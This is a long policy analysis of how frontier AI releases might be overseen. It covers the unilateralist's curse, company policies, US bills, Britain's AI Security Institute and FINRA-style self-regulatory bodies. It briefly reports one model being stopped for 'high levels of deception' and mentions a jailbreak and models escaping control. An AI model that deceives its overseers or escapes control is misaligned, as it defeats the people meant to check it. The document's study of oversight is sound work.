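Letting each laboratory decide alone would lead to too many dangerous releases, even if they all cared only about the public good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why. It considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates the action's value, with some error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic member therefore decides for the group, however many others judged the action correctly. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the prize.

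Suppose five laboratories have each built a comparably dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of at least one dangerous release. For *N* laboratories that each have a probability *p* of making this mistake, the chance of at least one dangerous release is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

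If a second reviewer must also approve each model, and errs as often as the laboratory but independently, both will miss the danger in only 1% of dangerous models. Across five laboratories, the chance of at least one dangerous release then falls to 1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about 5%. However, the second review also holds back more safe models. If the laboratory and the reviewer each wrongly reject 10% of safe models, both approve only 81%, so the share wrongly held back rises from 10% to 19%.

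The value of this trade depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they do. The second approval stops nine more of every hundred dangerous models and nine more of every hundred safe ones. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, the reviewer does more good than harm only if releasing a dangerous model is more than 99 times as harmful as blocking a safe one. That is plausible for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, especially if its developer wants to publish the weights. It is much less plausible for a hosted model that is slightly better than its rivals at finding minor software flaws. A mistaken refusal also does less harm if the developer can fix the problem and apply again.

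The 10% error rate and the independence of the laboratories' errors are both assumptions. Laboratories that rely on the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes. If they always erred together, the chance of any dangerous release would be only 10%, but all five models would then be released together. Errors shared between a laboratory and its reviewer are a bigger problem, because they make the second approval less useful. In the table, the reviewer's overall error rate is always 10%, and the laboratories err independently of one another.

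| Who must approve | Chance of at least one dangerous release | Chance of wrongly holding back a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Each laboratory alone | 41% | 10% |
| Laboratory and a reviewer with independent errors | 5% | 19% |
| Laboratory and a reviewer who repeats half its errors | 23% | 15% |
| Laboratory and a reviewer who repeats all its errors | 41% | 10% |

A reviewer who reads the developer's own test results and asks the developer's staff to interpret them will probably be near the bottom of the table, and could add very little even if honest, well funded and legally protected. To be useful, a reviewer has to look for danger with different tests and different people from the developer's.

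Requiring more approvals can make decisions worse. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse: when any member of a group can block an action, as with vetoes in the United Nations Security Council, the group tends to block too many good actions. If five agencies each held a veto and each independently rejected 10% of safe models by mistake, together they would block 41% of them. This is a reason against requiring every interested department to agree.

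In principle, a laboratory could correct for the curse without a reviewer. It would consider what its optimism implies if everyone else has decided against release, and would demand a wider margin of safety. In one version of the model by Bostrom and colleagues, a member of a group of two should act only if the estimated benefit exceeds about half the size of a typical error, and a member of a group of four only if it exceeds the full size. A laboratory should therefore become more cautious as more rivals reach the same capability, but commercial pressure encourages it to be less cautious, since an extra rival makes delay more costly.

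*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without general consent has mostly done good, and notes that people often invoke the curse to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people who defied the majority. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably would not have. But they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures.

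Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but observes that existing institutions often limit the problem. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials are designed to catch them. Armstrong thought the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI would combine all three. The drug example also suggests a benefit to laboratories, since a developer can be bolder if a competent check comes later.

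### From a published promise to a right of appeal

The lightest limit is a policy that the company writes and publishes itself, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework requires stronger safeguards for such a model. OpenAI released Astra that same month, having itself set the threshold, run the assessment and decided that the safeguards were strong enough.

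A published policy gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to, but they also need to know whether the company follows it. In a letter to the Senate published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), twenty organisations complained that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies keep their own commitments. They asked for binding standards set by the government. But even a law can leave companies largely free to choose the level of risk they will accept. Just Security pointed out that the EU's AI Act does this by requiring developers to reduce serious risks without specifying by how much.

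A company can also give some power to people who do not profit from its sales. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees are not allowed to hold the company's stock directly. Trustees who disliked a release would have to work through the directors, who would have to overrule or replace the managers. This process gives the trust influence over the company's general direction, but it is slow for a decision due within days. The trustees also do not have to explain their decisions to elected officials.

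A stronger arrangement gives a named person the power to stop a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that this works only if the objection comes before the decision, from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on going ahead. They would judge the person in charge by how carefully that person decided rather than by the outcome. Otherwise people pick the choice that is easiest to defend, as when a surgeon keeps the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

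They also propose a test for any laboratory that claims to have such control. Its answer must contain four things:

- an identifiable person who owns the decision
- the date from which the arrangement applies
- a number that someone else can measure
- a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or an honest statement that nobody has

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra gets a mixed result. The company stopped the model, and the decision has a date. But Jain's explanation does not identify who was responsible for the decision, and "high levels of deception" is not a number. Anthropic does better, with its chief executive's name, a six-week delay and a pause that is in effect. Even so, Rosenbacke and colleagues most want to know how many decisions were challenged and how many changed as a result. The executive who can refuse a release is also responsible for the company's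 revenue.

The test exposes vague promises well, but it cannot distinguish a justified stop from an arbitrary one. Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic on 12 June would meet three of the four requirements, because it came from a named official, had a date and took two models off the market. Its main faults were that it gave no details of the danger and had a weak legal basis. The four requirements cover neither fault, although Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for written reasons elsewhere in their proposal. They acknowledge that their fifty historical precedents, from referees to bank supervisors, illustrate the idea and do not prove that it would work for AI. Three of them also disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

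Companies have begun to admit outside evaluators. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November) that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules on disputes and conflicts of interest. Anthropic has also started working with embedded evaluators.

Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this kind of access with bank supervision and find that it lacks three features: a bank does not pay its supervisor directly, the supervisor can escalate from questions to orders, and it ultimately has the power to act. They would pay AI supervisors from a pooled fund and let someone who does not report to the chief executive halt a release. A contract could set this up without a new law, but they admit that it would be least binding in the most important cases, since a laboratory facing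 an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work elsewhere. Legal powers can also go unused. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

Laboratories could be required to notify a public body before releasing a model, while keeping the decision for themselves. The unilateralist's curse arises partly because each laboratory doesn't know what the others concluded. A body that received notice from all five could tell the most optimistic one that the other four had held back similar models, and ask what it knew that they did not. Bostrom and colleagues list sharing information as the first defence against the curse, but warn that laboratories may still disagree afterwards and that the information may be dangerous to share. Notice would also give defenders time to prepare. The company could still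 release the model despite every objection.

Requiring outside consent would turn the worked example's second approval into law, but it has a drawback that the table does not show. If five laboratories decide separately and each wrongly holds back a safe model 10% of the time, the chance that all five do so is one in 100,000. If a single reviewer with the same error rate judges all five models and repeats any mistake across them, the chance that nobody gets a safe model is about 10%. A body with the power to refuse would therefore need a quick way to correct its mistakes. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest rules on how much evidence a stop requires and how long it lasts, a fast appeal, and a review of cases in which the supervisor chose not to act.

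All these limits restrain a company that wants to release too much. A right of appeal for refused applicants would address the opposite error. It would also intrude most on the company, which might have to serve someone it had turned away. Companies could reasonably object that they see signs of misuse they cannot disclose, and that they would take the blame if the applicant later caused harm. The refusal would have to stand during the appeal, because revoking access would not undo an attack the applicant had already built with the model. But appeals would have to finish within days, because a hospital that needs to repair its systems cannot wait months. The company could not fairly judge a complaint against itself, so an outside body would need the legal power to order access.

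## Could a government agency do the job?

A government agency could have the legal powers that a company's safety team and its invited evaluators lack. But most of the American proposals would not let an agency refuse an ordinary release. Officials could test models or halt them in an emergency, and the developer would decide the rest. The proposals also differ on who should do this work. The candidates include the Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments, a board drawn from several agencies, and a new department.

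### A stronger CAISI

OpenAI, one of the companies that would be regulated, made the proposal closest to existing arrangements. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which it published the day President Trump signed his June executive order, asks Congress to make CAISI a permanent body with its own powers and funding. The director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another cabinet-level official. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for evaluation before public release.

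Under OpenAI's proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The proposal would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation, which would give companies a commercial reason to cooperate.

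OpenAI writes that no single lab should decide the pace of AI development, yet under its plan each lab would still decide whether to release its own models. A published warning from CAISI would have some influence, because customers and courts could read it, but it would probably have the least effect on a company under heavy pressure to release.

The deadline is the weakest part of the plan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the requirement would bind developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. Suppose five developers each release a new model every two months, and one evaluation occupies a team for a month. CAISI would need to complete 30 evaluations a year. One team could complete only 12, so 18 models would be released unreviewed. Three teams could complete 36, which would be enough if the releases were spread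 out. These figures are invented, but they show that a government could weaken the review by underfunding it, without changing the law.

The House Science Committee's draft of June 2026 would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation in the Commerce Department within 60 days of enactment. A revision dated a few days later would have the Commerce Secretary appoint the director through an under secretary. That would put the director one level lower than OpenAI proposes and add another official who could delay or soften a warning.

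A unit inside a department has practical advantages. Mike Sexton of Third Way, a centre-left think tank, argues in *Check Before Launch* (2026) that CAISI would fit well beside the bureau that runs export controls, and that it could use classified information more easily than a private auditor. But CAISI's director would work for a political appointee, and a Commerce Secretary who wanted a particular result could replace the director or withhold staff.

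### Emergency powers under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would also place the regulator in the Commerce Department. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would write rules, receive incident reports and license private "independent verification organizations" to assess the largest developers. These experts could not stop a model themselves, because only the Commerce Secretary could order a developer to stop.

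The Secretary would also appoint the Under Secretary. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the president appoints all the other under secretaries of commerce and the Senate confirms them. It attributes the difference to drafting, because an earlier version of the bill gave similar duties to a CAISI director whom the Secretary would appoint. Still, senators would have no chance to question one of the most important AI regulators in the world before the appointment.

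The bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier to report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards were adequate, including those for models it used only internally.

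A developer would not need approval to release a model, but would have to publish a report on each new model by the day of its release. If the release was confidential for security reasons, the developer could postpone publication by sending the report to the Under Secretary. A company could therefore run a programme like Project Glasswing much as before and choose the partners itself.

The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous new model could fall below the threshold, where even the emergency power would not apply to it.

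The Secretary could use that power only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a serious attack or crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, including its use of models.

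An order could restrict development, release or internal use. It could also apply only to certain people or purposes, so the Secretary could use it to confine a model to an approved list. The procedure has four steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent.
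2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request.
3. The Secretary may then issue a final order for 90 days, and can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new written finding.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

This would have improved on the letter Anthropic received in June. The Secretary would have had to describe the source of the risk "with reasonable particularity", state what would end the order, and send Congress a copy within three days. At a hearing, Anthropic could have seen all the information behind the order.

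But the bill would leave much of the Secretary's discretion intact. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can act without that official's agreement. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, presides over the hearing. Apart from certain constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until a final one replaces it. The Secretary has to publish only final orders. The June suspension lasted less than three weeks, so a similar one could begin and end without a court ruling or a public explanation. Customers who lost access would have no right to request a hearing.

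The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials therefore could not use export controls for this purpose. They could still restrict a model on other grounds, such as a danger too small to meet the definition.

In exchange for these federal rules, states would lose much of their power over frontier developers. The bill overrides state requirements on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft limited this override to three years, but the July bill has no time limit. OpenAI also wants a single national framework. The organisations behind ARI's letter to the Senate asked instead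 for a federal minimum that states could exceed. They have a point while the federal system is untested, because if it proved weak or badly run, there would be no state rules on these matters to fall back on.

### A board, a commission or a new department

Responsibility could also go to a board drawn from existing agencies. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would create an AI Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. The heads of the institute, the Commerce and Treasury departments, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would each choose at least one member. The Commerce Secretary would add outside experts, some of them affiliated with AI companies. Members would elect their own chair and vote on replacements. These rules would limit political control over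 the board, but also give elected officials less say over who sits on it.

The board would design tests and recommend good practice. Developers would give their models, including the weights, to the NSA's AI Security Center rather than to the board, at least 21 days before release. The NSA would offer voluntary security guidance, and operators of critical infrastructure could test the model's effect on their own systems. This would give some defenders a legal route to early access, which they lacked in 2026. It would also give a copy of each new model to the NSA, which has its own use for hacking tools.

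These provisions would not let the board or the NSA refuse a release. A developer that withheld a model from the NSA would have seven days after a warning to withdraw it from the market and hand it over, but that remedy would not work for published weights. Senate Democrats later proposed a bill to create an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to models. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked the bill in September.

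If a board did have the power to refuse, voting by majority would help it avoid mistakes in both directions. Suppose each of five members judges a model wrongly 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of them are wrong is

10 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.9%.

By comparison, five agencies that each held a veto would together block 41% of safe models. In practice, a board's members would read the same test results and hear the same briefings, so their errors would overlap and the benefit of having a board would be smaller. Members from different agencies, with their own evidence, might preserve more of that benefit, but they may also vote for their agencies' interests.

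Independent regulators in the United States are usually commissions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has five members who serve staggered five-year terms, with no more than three from the same party. It can refuse to license a reactor. Members who disagree with a decision can publish their reasons, which alerts Congress and the courts to weak points. A commission would therefore be harder to steer than a single official, although it would be less independent than commissions once were, because their members have lost protection from removal.

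A commission may be slow, and vacancies can leave it unable to act. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees, lacked a quorum from January 2017 to March 2022. An AI commission without a quorum would either let every model through or hold every model back, depending on the law's rule for missed deadlines.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a Department of Artificial Intelligence. As a cabinet member, its secretary could argue with the Pentagon or the Treasury as an equal and could bring scattered experts together. But the secretary would serve at the president's pleasure, so a department would be more exposed to the president's wishes than any other form of agency. A department responsible for AI in general would probably also have to promote the industry. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it had both promoted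 and regulated nuclear power.

Congress can decide the body's powers separately from its form. It could let a unit inside the Commerce Department refuse access to a model, or set up a commission that can only advise. A bill in the previous Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, as well as the chips and rented computing used to build them.

### The case for a power to refuse

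Sexton makes the most direct case for mandatory review. Developers would have to submit frontier models for an independent evaluation of whether they were safe to release, and could not release any that failed. Refusals would last for a limited time and be reversible where possible. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first. Either CAISI or licensed private verifiers could evaluate the models.

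Part of the argument is that the United States checks other dangerous products, including medicines, cars and nuclear technology, before they reach the public, and would not let a drug company withdraw from a review. The comparison is imperfect because an AI model's effects depend much more on its user's intentions than a drug's do. Staged access would partly address this problem.

Sexton also argues that the government already has a veto in practice, so the choice is whether rules govern its use. Sexton notes that the officials alerted to the Fable 5 jailbreak in June had taken no part in the earlier safety tests, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but met a very different response. Sexton bases the claim of similarity on a software company's comparison of the two models' coding, which is weak evidence of how easily someone could misuse them. The broader point holds without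 that comparison, because the government never showed that it had applied the same standard to both companies.

The main gap Sexton identifies in the FRONTIER Act is that it does not require anyone, inside or outside government, to decide beforehand whether a model should be released. The emergency power covers only dangers that are both imminent and catastrophic, so it would not cover a model that made moderately serious attacks much cheaper.

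A bipartisan group of senators was considering a broader power in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report on talks between Cruz, the Republican majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, and override state AI laws. A company could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would hold or who would run the tests, and had published no text by 14 September.

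Two other bills would put different departments in charge. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would create a testing programme in the Energy Department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons and have long done secret technical work. The programme would be compulsory and start within 90 days of enactment, according to Legisletter's summary. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against a model after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. Developers would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), one of the bill's sponsors.

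| Proposal | Who decides | What brings a model under it | Power over release | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | More than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations | Emergency orders only | House committees since July 2026 |
| Warner bill (S. 5061) | Board designs tests; NSA receives models | High performance at dangerous tasks | None; 21 days' access before release | Senate Commerce Committee since July 2026 |
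| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Energy Secretary | Training computation | Compulsory testing | Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Department | Risk of catastrophic harm from an advanced system | Emergency orders | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Under negotiation | Most advanced capabilities | Could block models judged unsafe | No text published by mid-September 2026 |

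The penalties differ as widely as the powers. Warner's bill sets a fine of at least $100,000 a day and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill at least $1 million. The FRONTIER Act allows up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order, and up to ten years in prison for anyone who does so wilfully. A company that only just met the FRONTIER Act's revenue test for the largest developers would take in about $4.6 million a day. Warner's minimum fine would be about 2% of that company's daily revenue, the Hawley–Blumenthal minimum about 22%, and the FRONTIER Act's maximum more than twice its daily revenue. A court could go above the minimums or below the maximum, but a large company might choose to pay a fine of 2% rather than comply.

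None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the November elections had essentially gone. A day later, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan. Senator Maria Cantwell has also put forward a set of principles, and two more House plans followed in November. But the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse and have to be introduced again.

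### Britain's institute and the case for separating testing from regulation

Britain has built much of the expertise that the American proposals call for, but without the legal powers. The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models by agreement with their developers. It cannot stop a release or compel a company to hand over a model.

The British government has considered giving the institute a firmer legal basis. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, with more distance from ministers. The government introduced no such bill in 2024 or 2025. A separate bill from the Conservative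 peer Lord Holmes, reintroduced in March 2025, would create an AI Authority. It would mainly coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them, and would not license frontier models.

Turning the institute into a regulator would end its dependence on the companies' consent, but might make them less open with its staff. Britain could instead keep the institute as a tester and give a new body the power to refuse access. The United States separates these roles in aviation, where the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and makes recommendations, while the Federal Aviation Administration writes and enforces the rules. Separation would let the tester criticise the regulator's decisions, but it would do less to keep companies candid, because they would know a bad test result could lead to a refusal.

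A British regulator would also have limited leverage over American companies. It could keep a model off the British market, but it could not prevent its release elsewhere. It might still have influence if its tests were good enough for other governments to rely on.

### Is government too slow?

The main objection to all these bodies is that government is slow and short of expertise. Developers release new models every few months, but Sexton concedes that an agency like the Food and Drug Administration can take years to decide. Sexton's example is a sunscreen ingredient the agency approved in June 2026, after years of use in Europe and Asia. A similar delay for a model that finds software flaws would leave defenders with older tools while attackers used whatever they could get.

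The timetable in the FRONTIER Act gives the objection some support. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules for verifiers. The largest developers would then have up to a year after the first suitable verifier was licensed to hire one, so their assessments might not begin until about 18 months after enactment. By comparison, less than five months separated Mythos Preview from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first "Critical" model. The Secretary's emergency power has no such waiting period, so the Secretary could issue orders for more than a year before the verifiers had produced any evidence.

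The best argument that a government agency could work quickly enough is that reviewing frontier models is a much smaller job than reviewing medicines. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories, and thinks a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent at that scale than a new industry of private assessors. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a public body can keep up with testing, by publishing results on two versions of Mythos Preview about a month apart. A regulator might be slower, because a refusal also requires reasons, a hearing and an appeal. But Congress could set short deadlines for each step, as the FRONTIER Act does for emergency orders.

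The companies do not have all the relevant expertise. OpenAI itself points to things only the federal government has, including classified intelligence, secure computing and specialists in biological and nuclear defence. Officials may know more than a company does about who is trying to misuse its model, even if the company may know best what the model can do. The government's more serious problem is a shortage of people who can test frontier models, which OpenAI proposes to address through faster hiring, competitive pay and temporary postings from industry. Those postings would bring in knowledge quickly, but from people who expect to return to the companies they had been reviewing.

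Even a well-staffed agency will sometimes miss a deadline, so the law has to settle what happens then. OpenAI would let the developer go ahead in every case. A safer rule would let the agency's delays hold up only releases that can't be undone. The developer could offer a hosted model with safeguards, because the agency could still suspend it later, but could not publish the weights of a model with signs of a dangerous capability.

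## Could a private body supervised by government do it?

A private regulator could afford the model testers that government agencies struggle to hire. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Mark Thomas (2026) estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, far more than any civil service salary. Thomas and others therefore want Congress to set up a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its industry under a government agency's supervision.

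### How an SRO works

Most of the AI proposals take the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. It regulates American stockbrokers and is a private corporation registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets. It works like this:

1. A firm that wants to deal in securities with the public almost always has to join. It pays fees and accepts FINRA's rules.
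2. A board of 22 governs the organisation. Ten governors come from the industry. The other 12 are public governors, who may have no material business relationship with a member firm.
3. FINRA proposes rules and the SEC approves them. The SEC can also strike out a rule, change it or add one of its own.
4. FINRA's staff inspect the firms. It can fine a firm that breaks the rules, or expel it.
5. A firm can appeal to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

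The industry governors could win a vote despite the public majority. A vote of the full board needs 12 of the 22 governors, so the ten from the industry need only two others if they vote together. They may not, since brokers compete with each other.

Congress has used the same form for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing. The balance between the private body and its supervisor can shift. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted in August 2026 that the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the government to "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". The exchanges' performance disappointed Congress, and in 1975 it gave the SEC much more power to review the exchanges' rules and disciplinary actions, write its own requirements and enforce the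 law directly.

### The proposals of summer 2026

The first of the three best-known proposals is Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (25 June 2026). It describes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, with a board of independent directors and industry representatives. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy department could supervise it. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. The paper accepts 10<sup>26</sup> training operations as a temporary threshold for a frontier model, until the FARO or a federal standards agency has a test of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

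At first the FARO would check procedures. Each company would publish its own safety framework, and independent auditors would examine once a year whether the company had followed it. A company with a lax framework could therefore pass every audit. The auditors would report to the FARO in confidence, after giving the company a chance to fix what they had found. Before releasing a materially new model, the company would also attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework. Google expects the FARO to develop common standards later, and says companies "could be required" to have their models audited against them. Google's own announcement, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), calls the audits voluntary.

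Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, went further in an essay of 14 July. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, developers would share each frontier model with a new standards body up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Most board members would be independent, and the body could coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the dangers grew. Hassabis wanted the body to be running by the end of the year.

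*A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the proposal. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the pragmatic case for starting with volunteers but wanted a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory. Bengio's concern is reasonable, because "effective and robust" is a loose condition, and a company that disliked its results could argue that the tests were not ready.

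Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a plan for a similar body that would report to the SEC. According to the version in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan and President Trump had not yet seen it. Nobody had settled how the body would test models or who would pay for it. In August officials circulated a draft executive order to create an SRO for AI, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that it had gone no further. Thomas thinks it takes a statute to make membership compulsory and the rules binding, so an order alone would not have been enough.

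### Thomas's design

In April, Thomas argued in Lawfare for an AI SRO because he sees the risks of AI as fundamentally a collective action problem. In July he set out how to build one, working out the details that the other proposals leave open.

Membership would be compulsory for every company with a model trained on 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more. The supervising agency would update this threshold and eventually replace it with a test of capability. It could also require a company to join if the company had plainly arranged its business to stay below the threshold. Thomas gives these powers to the agency because the threshold determines both who bears the costs and who votes on the rules, so existing members would be tempted to set it to suit themselves.

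Member companies would elect the industry governors, which makes it harder for any one company to push through rules that hurt its rivals. Elections may not change much at first, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, compared with FINRA's more than 3,000 member firms. If five companies elected five governors, each would probably get its own seat. Thomas accepts that founding members may each need a seat for a transitional period, and would require elections once membership passed a set number. With so few companies at the frontier, the transition could last a long time.

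Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose a candidate for each independent seat, who would need the support of most industry governors and most of the sitting independent ones. The supervisor could veto the choice. Thomas expects this process to produce governors whom the industry respects. But on a board like FINRA's, five of the ten industry governors could block any candidate, and they would be most likely to block one with a record of criticising the companies.

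The body's technical staff would draft the rules, and the supervisor would have to approve them. The supervisor could also demand a rule on a subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the body's response was inadequate. Thomas combines two existing models. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the electricity industry's SRO to propose a standard but, he says, cannot impose consequences for a poor response. The SEC can rewrite an SRO's rules itself. Without the threat of the supervisor stepping in, an SRO's easiest course would be to write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop.

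Models would have to pass a series of safety evaluations before deployment, even if a company used them only internally. A developer that disputed a finding would first try to settle with the staff. It could appeal a formal decision to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. The SRO would handle lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and the supervisor would handle serious cases, including suspensions of models already in use.

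A levy on computing providers would pay for all this. The providers would pass the cost on to their customers, so no single AI developer could threaten to withhold its share. Suppose the SRO employed 300 engineers at $1 million each, and customers spent $300 billion a year on the computing that the levy covered. A levy of 0.1% would pay the engineers' salaries. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the money could be raised. The levy would not fully separate the SRO's funding from the industry, because Google is both a frontier developer and a large seller of computing.

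| Design | Supervisor | Board | Money | Before a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Independent and industry directors | Industry | Developer attests that it followed its own framework |
| Hassabis | Federal government | Independent majority | Industry | Up to 30 days of tests, voluntary and later compulsory |
| Bessent | SEC | Not known | Undecided | Undecided |
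| Thomas | An enlarged CAISI in the Commerce Department | Independent majority, elected industry seats | Levy on computing | Model must pass safety evaluations |

Congress could give a government agency the same advantages: high pay, industry funding, faster procedures and experts on its committees. Thomas replies that it never does. Congress has never granted all of these together, but it has granted some of them to government agencies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded by those banks and sets its own pay scale, although its salaries are far below $1 million.

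An SRO also needs a competent supervisor, so the government would still have to build one. Thomas would split CAISI and turn its testing and coordination work into the core of the new agency. Yet CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Kahn noted that the administration had already replaced its first choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic.

### What the courts allow a private regulator to do

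The US Constitution limits how far Congress can give government power to private bodies. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may use that power only if it "functions subordinately" to an agency with authority over it. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, used that wording in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026). Its cases on horse racing show what the doctrine requires in practice.

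In 2020 Congress gave a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve each rule, but could review only whether it was consistent with the statute. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC answered that it had no power to question the Authority's view. The Fifth Circuit held in 2022 that such limited review put the private body above the agency. Congress then gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, in language borrowed from the law that governs the SEC and FINRA. Three appeals courts have since accepted the arrangement for making rules.

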